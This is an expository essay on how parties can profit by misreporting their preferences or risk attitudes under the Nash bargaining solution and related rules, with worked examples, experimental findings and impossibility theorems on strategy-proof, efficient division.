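With a single good, the guarantee is that whenever the reports lead to a division, each party gets at least its halfway share, the amount it reports to be half as good as the whole unit. The halfway share is 1/2 for a linear report and 1/4 for √x. It can't exceed 1/2 for a concave report, so the concavity rule in effect caps each party's demand at half of the unit, and both parties can make the largest permitted demand and still reach an agreement. Without the rule, a party can demand more. For example, its halfway share is about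 0.71 if it reports x².

If the two halfway shares add up to more than one unit, no division can satisfy the guarantee for both parties. In Gómez's game, they then toss a coin for the whole unit. Nash's approach gives the same result if both claim to enjoy risk. For example, if both report x², an even split appears to be worth 0.25 to each and the coin toss 0.5. But if one of them really has square-root utility, that party has given up a sure half for a gamble it values no more than a sure quarter. Gómez applies the coin toss more broadly, whenever the graph of reported utilities is not convex. In some of these cases, maximizing the product over all possible gambles would give a different outcome.

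No report is now a dominant strategy, and the game has many equilibria. In Gómez's example, where party 1 has square-root utility and party 2 is risk neutral, party 1's share in an efficient equilibrium can be anything from 1/4 to 1/2. Each party must like the division at least as much as the coin toss for the whole good, so party 1 must get at least 1/4 and party 2 at least 1/2.

For example, suppose party 1 honestly reports √x, while party 2 claims that its utility is 1 − √x when party 1 gets x. Party 2 is pretending to enjoy risk, since it claims to value half the unit at only about 0.29. The two reported utilities add up to 1 at every division, so their product is largest when both are 0.5, which is when party 1 gets a quarter. Party 1 would get a third if both were honest. Neither party can gain by changing its report. Party 2's halfway share, the share at which its reported utility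 is 0.5, is three quarters, so no report can bring party 1 more than a quarter by agreement, and a coin toss for the whole unit is worth the same to party 1 as a quarter. Party 1's halfway share is a quarter, so party 2 can't get more than three quarters. An even split is also an equilibrium, in which both claim to be risk neutral.

The parties can also get stuck with the coin toss. If party 1 reports the square of its share and party 2 reports the cube, their halfway shares are about 0.71 and 0.79. A more modest report would get party 1 at most 0.21 of the unit, and it would rather toss the coin. Party 2 is in a similar position. Yet both would prefer giving 40 percent to party 1 and 60 percent to party 2 over the coin toss.

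With so many equilibria, it helps to commit first. If party 2 can commit to a report before party 1 chooses, it can claim a halfway share of three quarters, and party 1 can do no better than accept the remaining quarter. If party 1 commits first, it can get half but no more, because party 2 would then prefer the coin toss. When reports must be concave, the order doesn't matter, since each party has a dominant strategy.

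Risk aversion is again a weakness, because a party that dislikes the coin toss will accept a worse division to avoid it. Someone whose utility is the fourth root of their share would accept as little as a sixteenth of the unit, so an opponent who committed first could take the rest. Gómez considers it an advantage of his version that the outcome no longer always favors the more risk-averse party and depends more on bargaining ability. But the range of outcomes depends on his assumption about what happens when the reports clash. If the parties got nothing instead of tossing a coin, any division of the unit could be an equilibrium. The same is true of Nash's 1953 game, in which the parties name the payoffs they want and get them only if both demands can be met.

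### When one side takes on the risk

When a contract transfers risk, the two sides may want to lie in opposite directions. In *Nash Equilibria in Optimal Reinsurance Bargaining*, Anthropelos and Boonen (2019) model an insurer that wants to pass the risk of its policies to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. Each company's risk aversion is a number between 0 and 1, and each chooses what number to report. Both value money linearly but give extra weight to bad outcomes, much as in Yaari's theory. Nash's rule, adjusted for unequal bargaining power, then determines the amount of risk transferred and the premium. Either company can still refuse the contract.

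The insurer transfers all of the risk if it appears more risk averse than the reinsurer, and none if it appears less risk averse. The premium lies between the values the two companies appear to place on getting rid of the risk. The insurer therefore wants to appear less risk averse than it is, to lower the premium, and the reinsurer wants to appear more risk averse, to raise it. But neither wants to misrepresent itself so much that there is no deal. In every equilibrium in which anyone gains, both companies report the same level of risk aversion, which lies between their true levels.

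Their worked example has an average loss of 1, taken here as $1 million. The true risk aversion is 2/3 for the insurer and 1/3 for the reinsurer, so the insurer would pay up to about $4.07 million to get rid of the risk, and the reinsurer would take it on for $2.54 million or more. A deal therefore gains them about $1.54 million in total. Suppose the reinsurer has four fifths of the bargaining power. With honest reports, the premium is $3.76 million and the reinsurer gets four fifths of the gain. When the companies choose their reports strategically, bargaining power no longer matters, and any premium between $2.54 million and $4.07 million can be an equilibrium.

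As in Gómez's game, committing first is an advantage, and here the first mover takes the whole gain from the deal. If the insurer moves first, it reports the reinsurer's true risk aversion. The reinsurer matches this, and the premium is $2.54 million, which leaves the reinsurer no better off than without a deal. If the reinsurer moves first, it reports the insurer's true risk aversion and charges $4.07 million.

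The lies don't reduce the total gain in these equilibria, because the insurer still transfers all of the risk. This depends on how the model treats ties. When both companies report the same risk aversion, they appear to have nothing to gain from a deal, and Nash's rule doesn't determine how much risk to transfer. Anthropelos and Boonen assume that the companies transfer all of it if the number they both report lies between their true ones, since both then benefit or at least lose nothing. There are also equilibria with no deal. If the insurer claims to be less risk averse than the reinsurer truly is, and the reinsurer claims to be more risk averse than the insurer truly is, neither can gain by changing only its own report.

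## Misreporting what one wants when there are several goods

Lies about risk attitudes leave the agreement Pareto efficient when everybody knows how each party ranks the bundles of goods it might receive. Often these rankings are private too, as when a separating couple divides its belongings and neither knows which items the other wants. A party can then gain by overstating the value of what it gives up and understating the value of what it keeps, so that it seems to have sacrificed a lot and received little.

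### A lie about two goods

Suppose two parties divide one unit of good A and one unit of good B, and get nothing if they disagree. Party 1 values all of A at 0.8 and all of B at 0.2, while party 2 values all of A at 0.2 and all of B at 0.8. Values are additive, so half of A and all of B are worth 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 to party 1. If both report honestly, Nash's rule gives A to party 1 and B to party 2, and each gets a utility of 0.8.

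Now let party 1 claim that A is worth 0.21 to it and B 0.79. Relative to B, it still appears to want A slightly more than party 2 does, so it still gets A. But A now seems to be worth little to it, and the rule makes up for this with a share y of B. The reported product is

(0.21 + 0.79y) × 0.8(1 − y),

which is largest at y = 0.58/1.58, or about 0.367. Party 1's true utility rises from 0.8 to about 0.873. Party 2's falls to about 0.506, just above the 0.5 that the midpoint guarantee secures for it. Party 2 loses four times as much as party 1 gains, because it values B four times as highly.

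A market gives the same division, which helps explain why the lie works. With additive values, the Nash solution is what people would buy if each had the same amount of money, the money had no other use, and prices made demand equal supply. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017) traces this to a 1959 theorem by Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale. Suppose each party has one token. With honest reports, each good costs one token. When party 1 exaggerates how much it wants B, the price of its favorite good, A, falls to 0.42 and the price of party 2's favorite, B, rises to 1.58. Party 1 can then buy all of A and spend the remaining 0.58 on B, while party 2's token buys only 63 percent of B.

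Party 1 gains only if it exaggerates by the right amount. It gets none of B until it claims to value B more than A, so a mild exaggeration achieves nothing. If it exaggerates too much and reports 0.19 for A and 0.81 for B, it appears to want B more than party 2 does. The rule then gives it 62.5 percent of B and none of A, for a true utility of only 0.125. The best lies are therefore only slightly smaller than ruinous ones. Since the boundary is party 2's own valuation, a party can't lie well without knowing what the other side wants.

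Other rules make lying easier. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, party 1 could report 0.7 and 0.3 and get 9 percent of B, for a utility of 0.818, without knowing much about party 2. Bogomolnaia and colleagues compare the rules for additive values in general. They find that under a rule like Kalai and Smorodinsky's, slightly exaggerating one's value for what one doesn't get is always in the profitable direction, while under Nash's rule that direction depends on everybody's values. *Incentive ratio* shows that a lone liar can at most double its utility in a wide class of such markets.

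Party 1's lie is unfair to party 2, but no further trade could help both because party 1 still has all of A. Barzanti and Mastroleo (2018), in *On the Actual Inefficiency of Efficient Negotiation Methods*, show that a party who knows the other's utility function can manipulate the Nash solution in this way and keep the outcome efficient under the true utilities. With some other negotiation methods, manipulation always reduces efficiency.

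### When both parties lie

If both parties lie, both can end up much worse off. Suppose party 2 mirrors party 1's lie by claiming to value A at 0.79 and B at 0.21. Each then appears to prefer the good the other actually wants, so the rule gives B to party 1 and A to party 2, and each has a true utility of 0.2. If party 1 can only report the truth or its own lie, lying raises its expected utility only when the chance that party 2 also lies is below about 19 percent.

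Parties who can adjust their reports to each other have better options. Sobel describes many equilibria of the distortion game, in which each party may report any concave, increasing utility function. The equilibrium outcomes include every allocation that a market could produce under the true utilities if both parties had the same income and neither could buy more of a good than exists.

Without the cap on purchases, the two goods in the example must cost the same, because if A were cheaper, party 1 would try to buy more than one unit of it. With the cap, party 1 buys all of A and spends the rest of its income on B, so the market can clear whenever A's price is between 20 and 80 percent of the two goods' combined price.

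- At 20 percent, party 1 gets all of A and 37.5 percent of B, so its utility is 0.875 and party 2's is 0.5.
- At 50 percent, each gets its favorite good and has a utility of 0.8.
- At 80 percent, party 1 has 0.5 and party 2 has 0.875.

Each party's equilibrium utility can therefore be anything from 0.5 to 0.875.

To reach one of these outcomes, both parties report the market prices as their values. For example, suppose both claim that A and B are worth 0.5 each. Any division that gives each party one unit in total then has the same product of reported utilities. Sobel's game lets the parties say how they would break such ties, and they can agree to give A to party 1 and B to party 2.

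Neither party can do better by changing its report. Party 2 claims to value the goods equally, so the midpoint guarantee gives it at least one unit in total, whatever party 1 reports. That leaves at most one unit for party 1, and the best unit it could have is all of A. Party 1's report limits party 2 in the same way. The honest outcome can therefore occur in equilibrium even though both parties are lying. Honest reports are not an equilibrium, because each party could gain by lying while the other was honest.

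Adsul, Babu and colleagues (2010), in *Nash Equilibria in Fisher Market*, work out all the equilibria for two buyers who must report additive values. In every equilibrium, both buyers report the same values and the outcome is efficient. Party 1 does best in the equilibrium where both report party 2's true values, and vice versa. In the two-good example, party 2 is honest and party 1 copies it, which gives party 1 0.875. Party 2 can't gain by lying, because at those prices everything it can afford is worth at most 0.5 to it. Adsul and colleagues expect people in practice to report a mixture of their own values and their guess about the other side's. They also find that a mediator who privately advises each buyer what to report can't make both better off than in an equilibrium.

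An honest party in the example always gets at least 0.5, because the midpoint guarantee applies to its true utility. It would also get 0.5 in its worst equilibrium, so a party who expects the worst loses nothing by being honest. Velez (2012), in *Sincere and sophisticated players in the envy-free allocation problem*, finds the same for people who commit to telling the truth when they divide indivisible goods and money by a rule under which nobody envies anyone else's share.

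The choice of bargaining rule matters little in these equilibria. Sobel's result also covers Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, and Sobel later proved it, in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, for a rule that rescales each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 and maximizes the sum. Kıbrıs extends it to any rule whose outcome is efficient according to the reports and leaves nobody worse off than disagreement would. These rules can pick different outcomes when people report honestly, but they have the same equilibria when people report linear utilities.

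### More parties and public goods

Kıbrıs also extends the result to parties who start with different amounts of each good and keep them if talks fail. Each party's income is then the value of its starting goods at market prices, rather than an equal income. For any number of parties, every allocation of the capped market is an equilibrium outcome.

Conversely, whenever linear reports are in equilibrium, the outcome is a market allocation. This holds for any two parties. For larger groups, Kıbrıs needs to assume interiority, meaning that each party prefers any bundle containing some of every good to any bundle that lacks one. If two parties report different linear functions, an outcome that is efficient by those reports leaves at least one of them without some good. Under interiority, that party would rather have what it started with, and it can do at least that well by reporting honestly.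 So in equilibrium everybody must report the same values, which then act as prices.

Interiority holds in the previous section's example where each party got three quarters of its preferred good and a quarter of the other, because a party that lacked even one of the goods would have zero utility. If each starts with half of everything, that division is also the only market allocation, so they lose nothing by lying with linear reports. William Thomson obtained a similar result in the 1980s for groups whose utility is linear in one good, such as money, a case that interiority rules out.

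Without such assumptions, three parties can end up in a wasteful equilibrium. Adsul and colleagues describe a market with two goods where the buyers have 50, 100 and 50 units of money, which corresponds to giving the second buyer twice as much weight in the Nash product. The first and third buyers both value the goods at 2 and 3, and the second buyer values them at 4 and 9. In one equilibrium, the first buyer pretends to care almost only about the first good, and the third buyer almost only about the second. The second buyer gets a utility of 6.75 and the others get 1.25 each. The second buyer would like to trade some of the first good for more of the second, and the third buyer would accept, but the third buyer has claimed to hardly want the first good. In another equilibrium, all three report 2 and 3, and the second buyer gets 7.5 while the others still get 1.25 each.

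Lies about public goods can be more damaging. A public good is one that everyone enjoys once someone has paid for it. The counterpart of a market allocation is a Lindahl allocation, in which each party pays its own price per unit, the prices add up to the cost, and everyone wants the same quantity at the price they pay. Kıbrıs proves that, under interiority, the equilibria in linear reports lead exactly to the Lindahl allocations for any number of parties.

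But without interiority this can fail even with two parties. Suppose two towns negotiate over flood protection, and each values a dollar's worth of it at 80 cents. They should build it, because together they value it at $1.60. If each claims to value it at only 10 cents, they build nothing. If one town then reports the truth, they still build nothing, because the reported values add up to only 90 cents. To get the protection built, that town would have to claim at least 90 cents, and it would then pay at least 90 cents for something worth 80 cents to it. Neither town can gain by changing its report alone, so both remain unprotected.

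Interiority rules this out because a town with no flood protection would then give up almost anything to get a little. Kıbrıs shows that with two parties and a continuous bargaining rule, understatement is the only problem. When the linear reports in equilibrium add up to at least the cost, the outcome is a Lindahl allocation even without interiority.

### When mutual lying is wasteful

These results suggest that when everyone lies, the outcome may still be an allocation that an economist would have recommended. Velez and Thomson (2012), in *Let them cheat!*, reach this kind of result for a rule of their own. The rule measures a person's sacrifice by the size of the set of feasible bundles that the person would prefer to the one they get, and chooses the allocations where everyone's sacrifice is equal and as small as possible. When people misreport their preferences, the equilibrium outcomes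 are exactly the equal-income market allocations for the true preferences, with purchases capped at the supply. This requires all the goods to be normal, meaning that people want more of each as they get richer. Without that condition, the equilibrium may not be efficient, as Velez and Thomson found in a 2009 version of the paper.

The case for optimism is weaker for Nash's rule because the matching result covers only linear reports. Gómez mentions that Sobel found a "non-pathological example" of an equilibrium with nonlinear reports, and that nobody had characterized the full set of equilibria.

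Such equilibria can be wasteful, as the two-good example shows. Suppose both parties claim that they want A and B almost only in equal amounts, like left and right shoes. Nash's rule then gives each party half of each good, which is worth 0.5 to it, although each would get 0.8 if both were honest. Neither can gain by changing its report. Party 2 claims that half of each good is worth half of its best possible gain, and that it would give up a little of one good only for a lot of the other. Because of the midpoint guarantee, party 1 can get only bundles that leave party 2 at least that well off by its own report, and all of these are worth at most 0.5 to party 1. This is the worst equilibrium for both parties, since either could get 0.5 by being honest.

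In some games, every equilibrium leaves both parties worse off than honesty would. Brânzei, Chen and colleagues (2014) study buyers in *The Fisher Market Game* who want goods in fixed proportions and can lie only about those proportions. Suppose two parties each mix a drink from A and B. For a full batch, party 1 needs one unit of A and half a unit of B, while party 2 needs half a unit of A and one unit of B.

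- If both are honest, each can make two thirds of a batch.
- If only party 1 lies, it can claim to need 0.75 of A and 0.5 of B. It then makes three quarters of a batch and party 2 makes half.
- In equilibrium, neither can make more than half a batch. For example, both may claim to need equal amounts and get half of each good.

Sobel's theorem implies that the honest outcome would be an equilibrium outcome if the parties could report linear utilities. If both claimed to value A and B equally, party 1 could ask for two thirds of A and one third of B, and neither party could gain by changing its report. Restricting reports can therefore remove the equilibria in which lying is harmless. Kıbrıs conversely suggests that a planner could steer people toward market allocations by allowing only linear reports or by publicizing the equilibria that use them.

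Brânzei and colleagues also study how the ratio of total utility in the worst equilibrium to the largest total that any allocation could achieve changes as the number of buyers n grows. When buyers want goods in fixed proportions, this ratio can be as low as about 1/n. When their values are additive, it can fall to about 1/√n or lower, but not below about 1/n. These figures overstate the harm from lying, because Nash's rule may fall short of the largest total even when everyone is honest.

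Equilibrium also assumes that people have found compatible reports. Two parties who each try to copy the other end up with the goods they don't want, and even if they avoid this, they disagree about which equilibrium to aim for. In the example, one party's best equilibrium is the other's worst. Mutual lying is harmless only under fairly special conditions, such as when there are two parties, they report linear utilities, and they have settled on the same prices.

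### Feigned interests in experiments

Negotiators do tell such lies, including about issues on which they agree. O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, gave people in a simulated negotiation an issue on which both sides wanted the same outcome. A negotiator who notices this can pretend to want the opposite, then give way in return for a concession on something else. Participants did so in 28 percent of the negotiations. Some lied outright, and others hid their real preference when the other person made an offer they liked. The tactic was more common among self-interested people and less common when both sides realized they agreed. It also improved the outcomes of those who used it.

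Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016), in *The Misrepresentation Game*, asked what the best lie would be against an honest person who wants a fair deal. Suppose a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. He values every fruit at $5, while she values each apple at $10 and the oranges at nothing. If they aim for equal gains, she gets two apples and he gets the rest, so each gains $20. If she claims to like all six fruits equally, it seems fair to give her the apples and him the oranges, because each appears to get $15, though she really gets $30.

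The woman's incentive to lie depends on what she and the other negotiator think is fair. If they used Nash's rule, she could get all three apples by telling the truth, because $30 times $15 is more than $20 times $20. Because there is good evidence that human negotiators tend to want equal gains, Gratch and colleagues assume that they do.

When people simply rank equally sized issues, the best lie in their model, as in the two-good example, is to claim the opponent's ranking. Gratch and colleagues call this the "fixed-pie lie" because it makes the two sides' interests look completely opposed, which many people assume anyway. They checked all 14,400 combinations of rankings on five issues. When the issues were divisible, lying helped in every case except when the true rankings were the same, and the honest side always got exactly half of its maximum.

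But the liar has to know the opponent's ranking of the goods. In simulations where it had to learn this by asking questions and revealing information about itself in return, honesty sometimes did better. Early lies can trap the liar, as when it claims to love apples and then learns that the opponent doesn't want them either.

Gratch and colleagues tested whether people would accept such deals by asking 75 people recruited online to imagine dividing a basket of fruit. Everyone saw the same offer after reading a conversation with the other side. Eighty-eight percent accepted when the other side had pretended to share their preferences, compared with 58 percent when it had honestly described different preferences and 56 percent when it had said nothing about its preferences. People rated the offer's fairness at 3.7 out of 5 after the lie and 2.8 after the truth, and they trusted the liar about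 as much as the honest negotiator.

The groups had only about 25 people each, and nobody had money at stake. The honest negotiator had also just revealed that the offer gave it most of the benefit, so people may have rejected the offer because it seemed greedy, and might have accepted a more generous one from an honest negotiator. The experiment still suggests that a lie about preferences can make a lopsided deal look fair, at least to people who can't check the lie.

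Gratch and colleagues suggest checking such a claim by offering the other side the reverse of the deal. If the woman really liked all fruit equally, she would be just as happy with the oranges. In the two-good example, party 1 claims that its bundle, all of A and 37 percent of B, is worth 0.5 to it, which implies that the other 63 percent of B is also worth 0.5. Party 2 could therefore propose a swap, which would lower its own utility only from 0.506 to 0.494. Party 1 would have to refuse, because its true utility would fall from 0.873 to 0.127.

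## Why no efficient and fair rule always rewards honesty

Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule both reward some lies about risk and some lies about goods. If the parties may report any utility function, every rule that is both Pareto efficient and symmetric rewards some lies. Stuart Armstrong gave an elementary proof in 2011, using two small games and one lie in each. Economists had proved related theorems decades earlier, some of which don't assume symmetry.

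### Two games with the same reports

Two parties, X and Y, can agree on any of five options or on a gamble among those options. The table gives both parties' utilities for each option in two games, with X's utility first. Y lies in the 0.95 game and X lies in the 0.55 game. The middle column shows the reports after the lie, which are the same in both games.

| Option | True utilities, 0.95 game | Reported utilities | True utilities, 0.55 game |
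|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Q | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| R | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| S | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| T | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 |

In the 0.95 game, swapping the parties leaves the graph unchanged, so a symmetric rule must give them equal utilities. The only efficient agreement that does this is Q, which is worth 0.95 to each. Now suppose Y claims that Q is worth only 0.4 to it. Going by the reports, the efficient agreements are P, Q, R, the gambles between P and Q, and the gambles between Q and R. Y really values P at 1 and Q at 0.95, so P and any gamble between P and Q are worth more than 0.95 to it. Y therefore gains by lying unless the rule picks Q, R or a gamble between Q and R.

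For example, a rule that picks the efficient point where the reported utilities are equal would choose Q with probability 20/31 and P with probability 11/31. Each party's reported utility is then 19/31, about 0.61, but Y's true utility is 30/31, about 0.97. If disagreement is worth zero to both, Nash's rule chooses Q with probability 5/6 and P with probability 1/6, so Y's true utility is about 0.958. X's utility falls from 0.95 to 0.61 under the first rule and to 0.79 under Nash's.

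A strategy-proof rule must therefore choose Q, R or a gamble between them when the reports match the middle column. X can exploit this in the 0.55 game. That game is also symmetric, so honest reports lead to T, the efficient equal choice, which is worth 0.55 to each player. But if X claims that Q is worth 0.95 instead of 0.6, and S is worth 0.6 instead of 0.4, the reports match the middle column and X gets an outcome really worth at least 0.6. So any efficient and symmetric rule rewards a lie in at least one of the two games.

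The proof doesn't use Nash's other two conditions, about the units of utility and lost options. But it does assume that the rule depends only on the graph. A rule that also depended on what the options are could treat the two games differently, and de Clippel's objection to Nash's approach might support such a rule.

Some rules calculate the disagreement point from the reports. Fixing it from outside instead doesn't prevent lying, as Armstrong (2013) points out in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*. Neither lie in the proof changes the disagreement point, so if it is worth zero to both parties in both games, the reports still look the same.

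### The liar's menu

The proof shows only that lying helps someone in some game, but Armstrong later argued that the problem is much worse when one side knows the other's utility function. Suppose X is honest, and Y knows X's utilities and can report anything. By choosing what to report, Y can get any outcome that the rule would produce for someone bargaining with X. The choice of bargaining rule only determines this menu of outcomes. A rule is strategy-proof if an honest report always gets each party its favorite outcome on the menu created by the other's report.

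Under Nash's rule, the menu can include every option that both parties prefer to disagreement. Suppose X and Y are choosing a holiday, and staying at home is worth 0 to both. X values the mountains at 10, the lake at 6 and the beach at 1, while Y values them at 1, 6 and 10. If both are honest, they go to the lake. But if Y claims that the mountains and the lake are each worth −100 to it, much worse than staying at home, they go to the beach, and X gets 1 instead of 6.

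Y has to exaggerate a lot to get the beach for certain. If it claims only −10 for the mountains and the lake, Nash's rule picks a gamble with a 19 percent chance of the mountains and an 81 percent chance of the beach. The gamble is worth about 8.3 to Y, still more than the lake. If Y claims a value below −80, it gets the beach for certain.

The midpoint guarantee doesn't prevent this, because X's best possible gain is calculated only from the agreements that Y claims to prefer to staying at home. The guarantee still protects an honest party when the parties are dividing goods, because it is hard to claim that receiving something is worse than receiving nothing, but not when they are choosing a holiday or a policy that both must live with. If both parties misreport in this way, they usually end up with no deal.

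### Two people with goods to trade

The classic theorem for goods comes from Leonid Hurwicz in 1972. As Ju (2001) states it in *Strategy-Proofness versus Efficiency in Exchange Economies*, no rule for two people trading two goods is strategy-proof, efficient and individually rational. A rule is individually rational if it leaves nobody worse off than they were with their original goods, so people would take part voluntarily. Hurwicz assumed only that preferences are continuous and that people want more of each good and like mixtures at least as much as extremes.

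The two-good example from the previous section shows why. Party 1 values all of A at 0.8 and all of B at 0.2, and party 2 values them the other way round. This time, each starts with half of each good, which is worth 0.5 to it. Suppose party 1 tells the same lie as before, that it values A at 0.21 and B at 0.79. Its reported value for A is still slightly higher than party 2's, so an efficient rule gives it all of A before any of B. By its report, A is worth only 0.21, so an individually rational rule must also give it at least 36.7 percent of B to match the 0.5 it started with. Party 1's true utility is then at least 0.873.

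An honest report must give party 1 at least 0.873, or party 1 would gain by lying. By the same argument, an honest party 2 must get at least 0.873. But if party 1 gets 0.873, party 2 can get at most about 0.51, so no rule can satisfy both requirements. This argument doesn't assume symmetry, and it applies even to rules that depend on what the goods are as well as on the graph.

Without individual rationality, a rule can be strategy-proof and efficient by always giving everything to the same person. Partha Dasgupta, Peter Hammond and Eric Maskin showed in 1979 that this dictatorship is the only such rule for two people, but Ju notes that their proof relied on people being able to report discontinuous preferences. Zhou removed this reliance in *Inefficiency of Strategy-Proof Allocation Mechanisms in Pure Exchange Economies* (1990, published in a journal in 1991). His theorem covers two people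 and any number of goods, with preferences that are continuous, increasing and strictly convex, which means that people strictly prefer mixtures.

Later authors narrowed the set of possible lies and got the same result. James Schummer proved it for linear utility functions. *Strategy proofness and Pareto efficiency in quasilinear exchange economies* (Goswami, Mitra and Sen, 2014) proves it even when each person has utility θ√x + y, where x and y are the amounts of the two goods, and can lie only about θ. So even if two people can misstate only how much they want one good relative to another, no efficient rule that makes honesty the best choice gives both of them something in every case.

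With three or more people, some other rules are both efficient and strategy-proof, but they aren't much fairer. Goswami and colleagues give a simple proof of a result by Shigehiro Serizawa and John Weymark that no such rule guarantees everyone even a tiny minimum amount of goods.

### Choosing a dictator at random

Choosing the dictator by lottery can make dictatorship fairer. Each party writes down its favorite outcome, and a coin toss decides whose choice to carry out. A party's report matters only if that party wins the toss, and it then gets what it asked for, so it should report its true favorite, whatever the other party wants or reports.

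Tossing a coin for the whole good is wasteful when the parties are risk-averse. Suppose two parties with square-root utility divide one unit of a good. Each values the toss only as much as a sure quarter of the unit, so they would be just as happy if someone threw away half of the good and split the rest equally. If their utility were the fourth root of their share, the toss would waste seven eighths of the good, while two risk-neutral parties would lose nothing.

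Risk aversion isn't the only source of waste. In the 0.95 game, X would choose R and Y would choose P, so each gets an expected utility of 0.5, even though Q would give each 0.95.

Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, showed that rules that always reward honesty can't do much better. He considers procedures in which each person chooses one of finitely many messages, and the messages together determine a lottery over finitely many options. If each person has a dominant strategy whatever their utilities, the procedure must be a random mixture of schemes that each either let only one person influence the outcome or restrict the outcome to a fixed pair of options. For example, a group could draw two options from a hat and hold a majority vote between them.

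The theorem also covers procedures that never ask for preferences directly, so it applies to any negotiation that gives each side a dominant strategy. But it assumes that people might have any utilities over the options, which is more realistic for a choice between holidays than for a division of goods, where everyone is known to want more.

Requiring efficiency leaves even fewer strategy-proof rules. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studies ballots on which people rank at least three options. If a strategy-proof scheme never picks an option when everyone prefers some other one, it must let a single person, possibly chosen at random, dictate the outcome. If it must also never pick a lottery when everyone prefers some other lottery, the dictator must always be the same person. The Nash solution meets this stronger requirement, judged by the reported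 utilities, so a strategy-proof rule can do the same only if it is a dictatorship.

Random dictatorship isn't voluntary either, since the winner can choose an outcome the other party likes less than no deal. Giving the other party a veto would bring back the incentive to lie, because that party could gain by pretending it would refuse all but the most generous offers.

### What the liar knows

A strategy-proof rule must make lying unprofitable even for someone who knows what everyone else will report. Real negotiators usually know less. Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, call a lie safe if it never leaves the liar worse off than honesty would, whatever the others report. For example, in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, it is safe to bid slightly less than the item is worth to you, because bidding its full value gains you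 nothing even if you win.

Feigning risk neutrality is a safe lie under Nash's rule when two parties divide a single good and must report concave functions. With two goods and additive values, no lie is safe for party 1. Suppose party 1 values A at 0.8 but claims 0.7, and party 2 values A at 0.75. Party 1 then appears to value A less than party 2 does, and it gets a utility of 0.43 instead of the 0.53 it would get by being honest. Party 1 can also lose by overstating its value. If it claims 0.9 and party 2's value is 0.85, it gets 0.47 instead of 0.50. Any other false value has the same problem when party 2's value lies between the false one and the true one.

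Ignorance therefore gives honest parties some protection, but even a rule that discourages only obvious lies can be forced to be unfair. *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences* (2025) considers people who judge a lie only by its best and worst possible results. When two people divide one good, an efficient rule that discourages such people from lying must still be a dictatorship if it considers only a person's favorite amount in setting that person's share.

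Another approach is to give up on dominant strategies and design a game with a good equilibrium. Hannu Vartiainen proved that no game can produce an efficient and symmetric bargaining solution in every equilibrium. Echenique and Núñez (2026) discuss this theorem in *Compromise by "multimatum"* and get around it by having the parties take turns. One party proposes a set of outcomes. The other either picks an outcome from this set or proposes another set at least as large, from which the first party must pick.

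If the parties are dividing one unit, party 1 can do no better than propose every division that gives it at least half. Party 2 then picks the equal split. If party 1 proposed only divisions that gave it at least 0.6, party 2 could respond with the divisions that give party 1 at most 0.4. Lies about risk don't matter here, because the parties choose only among sure outcomes. But each needs to know the other's preferences, and someone has to decide how to measure the size of a set.

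### Which reports are possible

The theorems depend on the range of preferences people could plausibly have. With one divisible good and concave utility functions, an equal split is efficient and symmetric, and it is strategy-proof because it ignores the reports. Ju gives a similar example in which two people's incomes depend on chance but their total income doesn't. If both dislike risk and agree on the probabilities, giving each half of the total whatever happens is efficient. These examples fail once people may claim to enjoy risk, since an equal split would then appear inefficient.

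Another exception is when people want goods in fixed proportions, as in the example of the two drinks. Antonio Nicolò showed in 2004 that trading at fixed prices is efficient and strategy-proof in this case. If each party starts with half of A and half of B and they can trade one for one, each can make two thirds of a batch, which Nash's rule gives them only if they are honest.

Such exceptions are fragile. *Envy-free, efficient and strategy-proof division of a heterogeneous good between two agents* (2026) considers goods such as a strip of land, where a person may like some parts more than others. Each person has a balanced cut, which divides the good into two pieces that they like equally. A rule can be strategy-proof, efficient and free of envy only if people's possible preferences have at most two different balanced cuts in total.

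In groups larger than two, a rule other than random dictatorship can reward honesty if voters prefer their first choice strongly enough. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) studies a rule that chooses an option outright if all but a few voters rank it first, and otherwise picks a dictator at random. Suppose there are five voters, and four first places are enough to win. If three voters favor the lake and one favors the beach, a fifth who prefers the mountains could vote for the lake to make it win outright. This would remove a one-in-five chance of the beach, but also a one-in-five chance of the mountains. The fifth voter therefore has no reason to lie if they prefer the mountains to the lake at least as strongly as they prefer the lake to the beach. With two parties, the rule is the same as random dictatorship.

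### When every item is worth 1 or 0

If people can say only whether they want an item, so that its value is either 1 or 0, they can't lie about how much they want it. According to *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities*, if they are dividing goods and get nothing without an agreement, maximizing the product of their utilities is strategy-proof, and even a group that coordinates its lies can't gain. *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* (2026) finds that, for two people dividing indivisible goods, only rules that maximize this product satisfy strategy-proofness and five other conditions.

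With two changes to the setting, Nash's rule no longer always rewards honesty. In *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities*, each person's chances of getting the various items add up to 100%, and the disagreement point is what each person would get from an equal chance of every item. Suppose there are five people and five items. Persons 1 and 2 want only item 1, persons 3 and 4 want only item 2, and person 5 wants any of the other three. If everyone is honest, persons 1 to 4 each have a 50% chance of getting the item they want.

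Now suppose person 2 claims to want item 2 as well. The reports determine the disagreement point, so this lie raises person 2's disagreement utility. An equal chance of every item now appears to give it a 40 percent chance of something it wants, instead of 20 percent, so the rule has to give it more. Some of the extra comes from item 1, because taking it all from item 2 would make persons 3 and 4 bear the whole loss. Person 2 ends up with a 55 percent chance of item 1 and a 10 percent chance of item 2, which it doesn't want.

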